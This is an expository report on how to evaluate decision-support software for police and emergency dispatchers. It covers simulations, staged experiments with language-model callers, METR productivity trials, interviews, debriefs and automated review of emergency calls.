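In *Police Strategies for Fugitive Interception*, Cécile van Heukelom simulated suspects who escape by metro. Each suspect tries to reach a distant station, a station with a train connection or a random one. The police guard platforms or exits at stations chosen by a simple rule, such as covering the largest stations or surrounding the place where the suspect entered. No dispatcher receives advice in this model, so it compares police strategies rather than decisions with and without an aid.

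Guarding platforms worked much better than guarding exits, and police position mattered about five times as much for captures as the next most important factor. Faster reporting of the crime also helped. The suspect did best by starting at a central station and changing to a train, and worst by trying to get as far away as possible.

Much of the advantage of platforms comes from the model's rules for a capture. An officer on a platform has a chance to catch a suspect who passes through on a train, while an officer at an exit has a chance only if the suspect leaves by that exit. The model also treats all the platforms at a station as one, on the assumption that the police know the suspect's direction. At a real station with several platforms, an officer could easily be on the wrong one.

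The police caught the suspect in 38% of runs when they guarded random stations and neither side had information about the other, but in 29% when only the police received updates. Better information should not make the police worse, so either the simulated officers responded badly to the updates or there were too few runs to measure the rates accurately.

Van Heukelom found that changing the uncertain inputs made little difference overall. She attributes this to deep uncertainty, where nobody knows which model or probabilities are right, and calls for a more refined model and more runs. But ignorance about the real world would not by itself make a model insensitive to its inputs. A likelier reason is that the model's rules for a capture outweigh everything else. If so, more runs would make the results more precise without correcting the oversimplification.

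### A staged experiment with real dispatchers

To find out how an aid changes decisions, a police region could recruit 20 dispatchers and write 16 simulated chases in eight matched pairs. The chases in each pair would involve the same kind of crime, the same warning time, the same number of free cars and similar roads. Each dispatcher would handle all 16, using the aid in only one chase from each pair.

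A computer randomly assigns the aid so that each chase is aided for ten dispatchers and unaided for the other ten. It also shuffles the order of the chases for each dispatcher. If one chase turns out to be harder than its partner, neither condition then has an advantage. All the dispatchers practise with the aid beforehand so that their unfamiliarity with the software doesn't distort the results. Some should know the area and some should not, because Paoletti's interviews suggest that local knowledge matters a great deal.

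The researchers record the screen, the room and the radio, and log when the advice appears, when each order goes out and where each simulated car goes. These records let the control room replay every simulated incident, which it cannot do with real ones. In a few extra chases, the dispatcher could write down her plan before the advice appears, which would give D(0) and D(1) for the same person in the same incident. Writing the plan down may make her more reluctant to change it, so the researchers should analyse those chases separately.

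The suspect does not exist, so the researchers have to judge how good each deployment was. As with past deployments, they can score it against fresh simulated routes, here from both the hot and the cool model, or ask experienced dispatchers who do not know whether the aid was on to rate it. Before the dispatchers review a deployment, an assistant has to remove the aid's advice from the screen recording and any remark about "the computer" from the transcript. The script also needs branches so that a car at the right junction reports seeing the van.

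For n dispatchers, the estimated effect is the average difference between each dispatcher's mean score with the aid and her mean score without it:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar S_i^{\,\text{with}} - \bar S_i^{\,\text{without}}\right)$$

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100, and a dispatcher's score varies from chase to chase with a standard deviation of 30. With eight chases in each condition, the difference between a dispatcher's two average scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 30² / 8) = 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points, the experiment needs (2.8 × 15 / 10)² ≈ 18 dispatchers, or about 20 after a correction for the small sample. Those 20 dispatchers would run 320 staged chases, taking roughly half a day each. The smallest live trial described earlier needs about 700 real chases. The staged experiment needs fewer because a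 score is less noisy than a count of arrests and escapes. It would need more dispatchers if the aid helped some of them much more than others.

The Dutch aid had not been through such an experiment by 2025. Researchers in the United States have planned a similar experiment for emergency calls, though to test training rather than software. *Protocol: Simulation Training to Improve 9-1-1 Dispatcher Identification of Cardiac Arrest* (Meischke, Painter and colleagues, 2016) describes mock calls to real dispatchers at their own workstations or at a replica in their homes. A trained caller acts out three emergencies while an instructor listens, and the instructor then phones the dispatcher with feedback. In a later simulation test, the researchers measure how often and how quickly dispatchers start instructions for chest compressions.

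The publication is a plan without results, but the same mock calls could test a cardiac arrest alert if dispatchers saw the alert in a random half of them. Mock calls would also be easier to score than chases, because the scriptwriter decides whether the patient's heart has stopped, so each call has a right answer.

### Callers played by language models

Actors are expensive and find it hard to play the same caller identically dozens of times. Language models can now play the caller instead. Chen and Ma (2026) describe an AI training system that call-takers in Nashville use over ordinary telephone equipment. A model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o voices the caller, with a chosen age, emotional state and command of English. In six months, 190 users completed 1,120 sessions.

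The scoring is the best-validated part of the system. The researchers worked with local experts to turn 1,651 requirements from the call-taking protocols into formal rules, such as asking for the address within the first three turns. A language model is used only for narrow checks, such as whether the call-taker asked for the address, and the software then applies the rules. On 1,244 real calls, the scores agreed with experts' scores 94.3–95.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the best system that used only a language model. This is good evidence that software can check whether a call-taker followed the protocol. Chen and Ma do not test whether the training improves performance on live calls, and their system does not cover the dispatcher's choice of which car to send.

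Their data also show why a staged experiment needs incidents matched for complexity. In 940 of the longer sessions, trainees' scores fell by 6.7 percentage points for each unit on a complexity scale that combined the number of protocol requirements, the agencies involved and the caller's characteristics. If the aided calls were half a unit less complex than the unaided ones, an aid that did nothing would appear to raise scores by more than three points.

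The recordings helped when trainees disputed their scores. In 28% of the system errors that trainees reported, the evidence showed that the trainee had made the mistake. One trainee insisted on having verified an address, but the recording showed that the trainee had only asked for it, without checking the spelling or the cross-streets.

A language model can play the dispatcher too. In *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one software agent called for help and another answered, both using a database of medical and dispatch rules. Four physicians assessed 100 of these conversations. They judged that the simulated dispatcher contacted the right other services in 94% of cases, gave advice in 91% and told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%. With only 100 cases, the true rate for contacting the right services could be anywhere from about 88% to 97%.

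The physicians agreed well overall on the 20 cases that all four rated, but their ratings differed significantly on whether the questions were relevant and whether the software had contacted the right services. The study validates the conversations as medically plausible, but it provides no evidence about human dispatchers, because none took part as users or judges. The response time of 1.8 seconds in life-threatening cases comes from a simulated clock based on the number of utterances. Li and colleagues propose a controlled test with professional dispatchers as the next step.

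### Pressure, workload and the radio

Dispatchers in a staged incident know that nobody will die and that someone is watching them. They may read the advice more carefully than in a real emergency, which would inflate the measured rate at which they follow it. Nashville's experts judged that moderately complex simulated calls were about as stressful as real ones. That is encouraging, but measuring dispatchers' heart rates in both settings would test this more directly.

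Workload is easier to recreate. A dispatcher handling only one chase has time to study a map, but on a real shift she may also have a burglary and a road accident waiting. The exercise should include other calls, and the researchers should time her response to those too. Otherwise they will miss any harm the aid does by distracting her from other incidents.

The radio conversation is harder to simulate. In Paoletti's model, briefing the officers takes slightly longer than making the decision, so an exercise that ends when the dispatcher marks a position on a map could leave out half the process. Officers may object that a bridge is closed or mishear its name. Off-duty officers on a spare radio channel could play the street teams, and they should be free to disagree with the dispatcher.

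These differences make a staged experiment better at revealing problems than at estimating benefits. If rested dispatchers handling a single chase misread the map, busy ones probably will too. But an aid that helps in a quiet training room may be useless to a dispatcher who has no time to look at it.

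## Staff accounts, observation and records made at the time

An evaluator can ask dispatchers whether the aid helps them without needing any recordings. To answer, dispatchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the aid, and people can get that comparison badly wrong even in work they know well.

### Software developers who misjudged their own speed

The clearest evidence comes from programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI.

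Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even the lower end is 22 percentage points from their estimate after the trial.

Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from the times that the developers reported for each task. The developers could say how long a task had taken with or without AI, but not how long the same task would have taken the other way. Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

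### METR's trouble in keeping an unaided group

Those developers used the AI tools of early 2025, which are well out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the newcomers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because the comparison was missing many of the cases where AI helped most.

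Some developers refused to take part in METR's study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

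Surveys avoid the problem of withheld tasks, but they again depend on what people believe AI did for them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team, depending on how the question was worded. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

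A dispatcher who reaches a decision sooner may sincerely report that the aid helps, even if the cars end up in worse places.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot that compared two AI models with each other rather than AI with no AI. Everyone was given the same programming task and randomly assigned one of the models. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight. A control room whose staff will no longer work unaided could compare two versions of its software this way, but it would not learn whether dispatchers do better with either version than without it.

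### What carries over to dispatch

The 19% figure does not apply to dispatchers. The developers spent an average of two hours on each task and could consult the AI throughout, whereas a dispatcher gets one piece of advice and has a few minutes at most.

Like the developers, dispatchers probably find it hard to judge what would have happened otherwise, and they have less information to judge it with. The developers did similar tasks with and without AI and knew when each was finished, whereas a dispatcher never sees the result of the position she didn't choose. But she won't necessarily err in the same direction as the developers. She might overrate an aid that feels reassuring or underrate one that interrupts her.

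Whether staff have a reason to withhold tasks from a trial depends on how the trial works. A developer who held back a task could do it with AI outside the study. In the Swedish ambulance trial, a dispatcher who didn't press the button got no advice, so she gained nothing by keeping a case out. But if a police trial exempted the most dangerous chases and always showed the advice for those, a dispatcher who disliked working without it could label an ordinary chase as dangerous. It would be safer for the software to decide which chases qualify, using the call-taker's entry.

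Dispatchers are much more reliable about what they saw themselves. If they say that the advice usually arrives after the car has left, or that the map is unreadable at night, an evaluator should take the report seriously and can often check it.

### Fifty hours at the Welsh critical-care desk

Observation can show where an aid might matter before anyone builds it. In Wilson and colleagues' study of the Welsh control room described earlier, one researcher spent more than 50 hours watching and listening, and about 50 more in meetings and conversations with staff. The researcher then made structured records of 22 hours of work over three day shifts and two night shifts, using the first five hours to develop codes for who spoke to whom and why. Staff had some kind of exchange every two minutes on average.

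Wilson and colleagues found that sending a critical-care team involves at least three decisions. Staff first decide whether to open a call on the list, then whether to find out more from the scene, often by listening in on the live call, and then whether to send a team. Staff open more than half of all calls but obtain the fullest information on fewer than 2%. The researchers conclude that the first decision is the most promising place for an aid. An evaluator who counted only the teams sent would miss most of what such an aid changed. Since staff open a call with a mouse click, the system could log that decision without extra work.

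Managers and staff in the study also described an earlier attempt to help, in which call-takers could flag calls they thought would interest the critical-care desk. The call-takers found such cases hard to spot, so the flagged list contained many irrelevant calls and missed many relevant ones, and the service eventually removed the function. There are no counts to support this account, but it is still fairly convincing because the staff had worked with the flagged list themselves.

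Observation of this kind cannot measure an aid's effect. At fifteen dispatches a day, 22 hours of observation would cover about fourteen, far too few to compare aided decisions with unaided ones. To comply with the ethical approval, the researcher also had to sit where the screens were unreadable, and from there an observer could not tell whether a dispatcher was being shown advice.

### Reconstructing a decision in an interview

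The critical decision method is an interview that takes someone back through a difficult decision step by step. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* describes how he, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988 from work with fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute. The method extends the older critical incident technique. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), sets out the opening steps: choosing an incident, asking the main decision-maker to describe it from beginning to end, and building a timeline from the account.

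For the jeweller's robbery, the interviewer would let the dispatcher tell the whole story, then place each event on a timeline and check it against the log. Together they would mark the points where she could have acted differently, such as 21:05, when the bridge appeared on her screen. At each point, the interviewer would ask what she had seen and heard by then, what she expected to happen, what else she considered and what she was unsure of. Interviewers often finish by varying the facts, for example by asking whether she would still have chosen the bridge if a patrol had reported the van heading north.

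These questions can show why a staff member rejected advice, which is the hardest of the five facts an evaluator needs to get. They work better than asking her outright what she would have done without the software, because each one is about something she noticed or thought at the time.

*A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making* (Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon, 2026) used the method with four experienced call-takers at West Midlands Police in England. Each call-taker described one call from start to finish. The researchers transcribed the interviews, grouped statements about the same phase of work into a diagram, and checked the diagram with the participants. They wanted to separate thinking that improves a decision from effort that only tires the person making it.

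The call-takers said that most emergencies are obvious within the first minute, so the researchers expect little benefit from using software to recognise them, though they had thought this might be an obvious use. Confirming the caller's location looked more promising, because call-takers search several systems by hand when the location data are poor. Software could also remind them of the less common incident types. One call-taker said that "half the people in the room won't remember" the type for an unlawful encampment.

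The finding about locations seems sound, since the call-takers were describing searches they carry out themselves. The finding about emergencies is weaker, because a call-taker remembers the emergencies she recognised but may never hear about one she missed. In Copenhagen, where a registry supplied the true diagnoses, dispatchers missed more than a fifth of confirmed cardiac arrests. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon acknowledge that four people from one force are too few to generalise from. They also deliberately chose experienced staff, and new call-takers might find emergencies much less obvious.

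The method also favours unusual incidents, because people remember those in detail. It can show how an aid goes wrong, but not how often.

### How knowing the outcome distorts the account

Once people know how something ended, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, and they misremember their earlier view to fit. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. A dispatcher whose car caught the robber at the bridge may honestly remember leaning towards the bridge before the software suggested it, even if she wasn't.

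Errors in a dispatcher's memory can reverse the result of an evaluation. Suppose the aid changed her decision in 20 chases, and ten of them ended in an arrest. An interviewer later asks her in which chases this happened. She attributes all ten failures to the software but believes she would have made six of the ten successful choices anyway. The interviewer then counts 14 changed decisions with four arrests, a success rate of 29% instead of 50%. A dispatcher who admires the software could make the opposite mistake and blame herself for the failures.

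Interviewing the dispatcher before she learns the outcome helps, but a chase is often over within minutes. The interviewer can instead show her the log entries one at a time, in the order they appeared, and ask what she thought at each. This reduces the effect of hindsight but doesn't remove it, because she still knows about the arrest. Only an entry made before the outcome is completely free of hindsight.

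### Four small records

A control room that cannot replay its incidents could still collect a few such entries. The table gives rough estimates of the time this would take in a room where dispatchers handle 1,000 chases a year and reject the advice 300 times. The times per use are assumptions.

| Record | How often | Time per use | Staff time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher's own choice, entered before the advice appears | 200 random chases | 5 seconds | 17 minutes |
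| One-tap reason for rejecting the advice | 300 rejections | 2 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Automatic copy of what the screen showed | Every chase | None | None |
| Two-minute debrief with the street team | 100 random chases | 2 minutes for each of three people | 10 hours |

**The dispatcher's own choice.** Recording a plan before the advice appears, as in the staged experiment, could also work in live chases if dispatchers tapped the map instead of writing. This would capture their decisions before and after the advice for the same incident, which neither silent running nor an ordinary trial does. The developers in METR's first trial similarly forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before the coin flip, though nobody was waiting for them to respond.

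The total time is trivial, but it falls in the middle of an emergency. If the software takes 30 seconds to compute its positions, she can enter her choice while it runs without delaying the advice.

The main distortion is again her reluctance to change a recorded plan, though she may also tap any junction to dismiss the question. Asking in a random fifth of chases lets the evaluator measure that reluctance. Suppose the software asks in 200 chases, and her choice already matches the advice in 120 of them and she switches to the advice in another 30. The aid has then changed 15% of decisions, and she has followed the advice in 75% of chases. If she follows it in 82% of the other 800 chases, the gap of 7 points is about twice its standard error, so being asked has probably made her more reluctant to switch. In ordinary use, the aid would then change closer to 22% of decisions (82 minus 60),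 provided it never leads her to abandon a choice that already matched the advice.

**The reason for rejecting advice.** When a dispatcher rejects the advice, the screen offers a few buttons for the reason, such as "road closed", "no car free", "know something about the suspect" and "did not see it". Few people will tap the last one if their supervisor can read the answers. A busy dispatcher will tap the nearest button, and in the most urgent chases she may tap nothing, which would make the log selective again. Asking for a reason only after a rejection also makes accepting the advice slightly easier. The software could ask after the incident has closed, shuffle the buttons, and ask a similar question about a sample of accepted advice. The evaluator can check some answers, for example by asking the highways authority whether a road was closed.

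**What the screen showed.** The system records the screen automatically, so it captures urgent chases as fully as calm ones. This requires storage, some programming and time to read the results. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, which covered only 29% of the developers' working time. Advice stored as data would take much less time to analyse than video. The system must store it in the unaided group too.

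A stored screen shows the information available to the dispatcher, but she may not have read all of it. In the Welsh control room, each person at the critical-care desk has at least four full-sized screens and a tablet.

A computer should choose incidents for the two-minute debrief as they open, because a supervisor who chooses afterwards will tend to pick those that went very badly or very well. The crew first say what order they heard and where they went. The dispatcher then says what she ordered and why. Asking them separately, before they discuss the incident, keeps one account from influencing the other.

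Ten hours a year is not much time, but crews are harder to reach than that total suggests because they may already be on another job. Hospitals have the same difficulty. *How team debriefings can transform anaesthesia culture* recommends brief debriefs after single operations even when surgeons and anaesthetists finish at different times, and suggests that theatre nurses could lead them from a simple script. The evaluator should count missed debriefs, since they will probably come from the busiest shifts. Hindsight bias and politeness can also distort the debriefs that do take place, as a crew may not want to say that the dispatcher's order made no sense.

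### Debriefs also change performance

Debriefing staff is a way to measure their decisions, but it also improves those decisions. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples covering 2,136 teams and individuals. On average, performance was 0.67 standard deviations better with debriefs than without, or 0.54 after they removed three extreme results.

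They describe the main result as an improvement of about 25%. Their percentages match a standard conversion in which someone at the 50th percentile of the undebriefed group would rise to about the 75th, so the figure does not mean a quarter more arrests.

The 46 samples provide limited evidence about control rooms. Only six came from real work, where the gain was 0.56 standard deviations, and the rest came from simulations. Many of the studies did not assign people at random. The average debrief lasted 18 minutes, so a two-minute version may help less, although length showed no clear relationship with benefit. Debriefs led by a facilitator had three times the effect of those without one, but only two samples had no facilitator.

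Debriefs that used video or similar aids worked about as well as those that did not (0.66 against 0.62). This is encouraging for control rooms without recordings because it suggests that a team can learn a good deal from talking an incident through, though an evaluator would still want a recording.

*"A debriefer must be neutral" and other debriefing myths* reports that a more recent meta-analysis confirmed a gain of 20% to 25%. Keiser and Arthur published a meta-analysis of 61 studies in 2021. ACU, an Australian university, rates its quality as somewhat low because it did not analyse how much findings varied between studies and its checks for publication bias gave mixed results.

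An evaluation must therefore start debriefs in both groups. Suppose debriefs raise a room's arrest rate by 4 points, the aid raises it by 2, and the two effects add. If only the room with the aid holds debriefs, the aid appears to add 6 points. If both rooms hold them, the difference is 2. The effects may not add, because dispatchers who discuss the software's mistakes with crews could learn when to ignore it. The result would then apply only to rooms that hold debriefs. In a before-and-after study, debriefs should begin several months before the aid is launched, so that the improvement they bring does not coincide with the launch.

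### Automated review of emergency calls

Until recently, few control rooms listened to many of their calls because it took so long. A co-founder of GovWorx, which sells call-review software and so has an interest in a high figure, told the Detroit television station WXYZ that a person needs an hour and 17 minutes to review a seven-minute call (*A way to enhance our job*). Even at that rate, an evaluator could review a random sample of 100 such calls in 128 hours, or a little over three working weeks.

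Software can now go through every call. In March 2026, West Yorkshire Police became the first force in England and Wales to go live with a system called Post Call Analysis. According to *AI to unlock intelligence from control room calls* (2026), an announcement by the National Police Chiefs' Council, the system transcribes calls, summarises them and sorts them by topic. It also looks for repeat callers and signs of vulnerability, and checks whether staff gave the expected advice on preventing crime and preserving evidence.

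In the pilot, the system flagged 21% more calls as showing signs of hidden vulnerability than staff had recorded. The announcement does not report how many calls there were or how many of the extra ones were flagged correctly. Someone would have to listen to a sample of the extra calls to check.

Transcripts may help an evaluator most as a check on selective logging. The NPCC acknowledges that staff notes do not consistently capture what callers say. Transcripts could supply the missing count of urgent incidents, including those that staff barely documented, so that the evaluator could reweight the log as described earlier. The transcription software may make more mistakes when a caller is shouting or whispering, so the evaluator should check its accuracy separately for urgent calls.

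Long Beach, California, is testing GovWorx's CommsCoach for a different purpose. Long Beach Post's *AI will soon listen to and review 911 calls in Long Beach* (2026) reports that the software will transcribe and score each of about 600,000 emergency and non-emergency calls a year. Supervisors had aimed to check 12,000 and were falling short. The software flags calls for a supervisor to review, for example when a caller mentions a gun and the call-taker does not ask the necessary follow-up questions. The contract costs about $68,000 a year, or 11 cents a call. The city had hoped to finish testing by the end of March, but Hoodline's *Long Beach Pilots AI To Score 911 Calls* (2026) reports that it was still running a pilot in late April.

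Both systems review conversations with the public. The published descriptions do not mention radio traffic, so neither system would show whether an order reached the crew. A transcript also cannot contain a reason that nobody spoke aloud, or what two colleagues said across a desk. Scoring every call a room receives could therefore still reveal very little about why a dispatcher chose the bridge.

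Staff have reason to be wary. *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls* (Buono, 2026) reports that each call will count towards an employee's evaluation, with scores for qualities including tone and judgement. The city consulted the dispatchers' union before the contract went to the council, and says supervisors will make the final assessments. Hoodline reports that some dispatchers and advocates fear job losses and too much reliance on automated scores, and that one dispatcher told a local newspaper she was sceptical of the grading. These complaints are more about being judged by a machine than about being recorded. The West Yorkshire announcement quotes only senior officers, so it doesn't show what staff there think.

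Official statements about the data may add to the unease. The head of the Long Beach department told the Post that data and recordings would stay on the city's servers, but the city's privacy review describes data going to a government cloud service run by Amazon.

These worries affect the quality of the evidence as well as morale. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a review as a debrief only if its purpose was to help people improve, and they cite research showing that people share less and become defensive when an assessment could be used against them. Some police commanders in Queensland wanted cameras off during debriefs, perhaps for a similar reason. If one-tap reasons and debrief notes end up in personnel files, dispatchers will learn to give whatever answer is safest for them.

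Constant scoring can also change how people work, so an evaluator should start it, like debriefing, in both groups well before the aid arrives. Before collecting anything, she should agree with the union that managers will not see individual answers.
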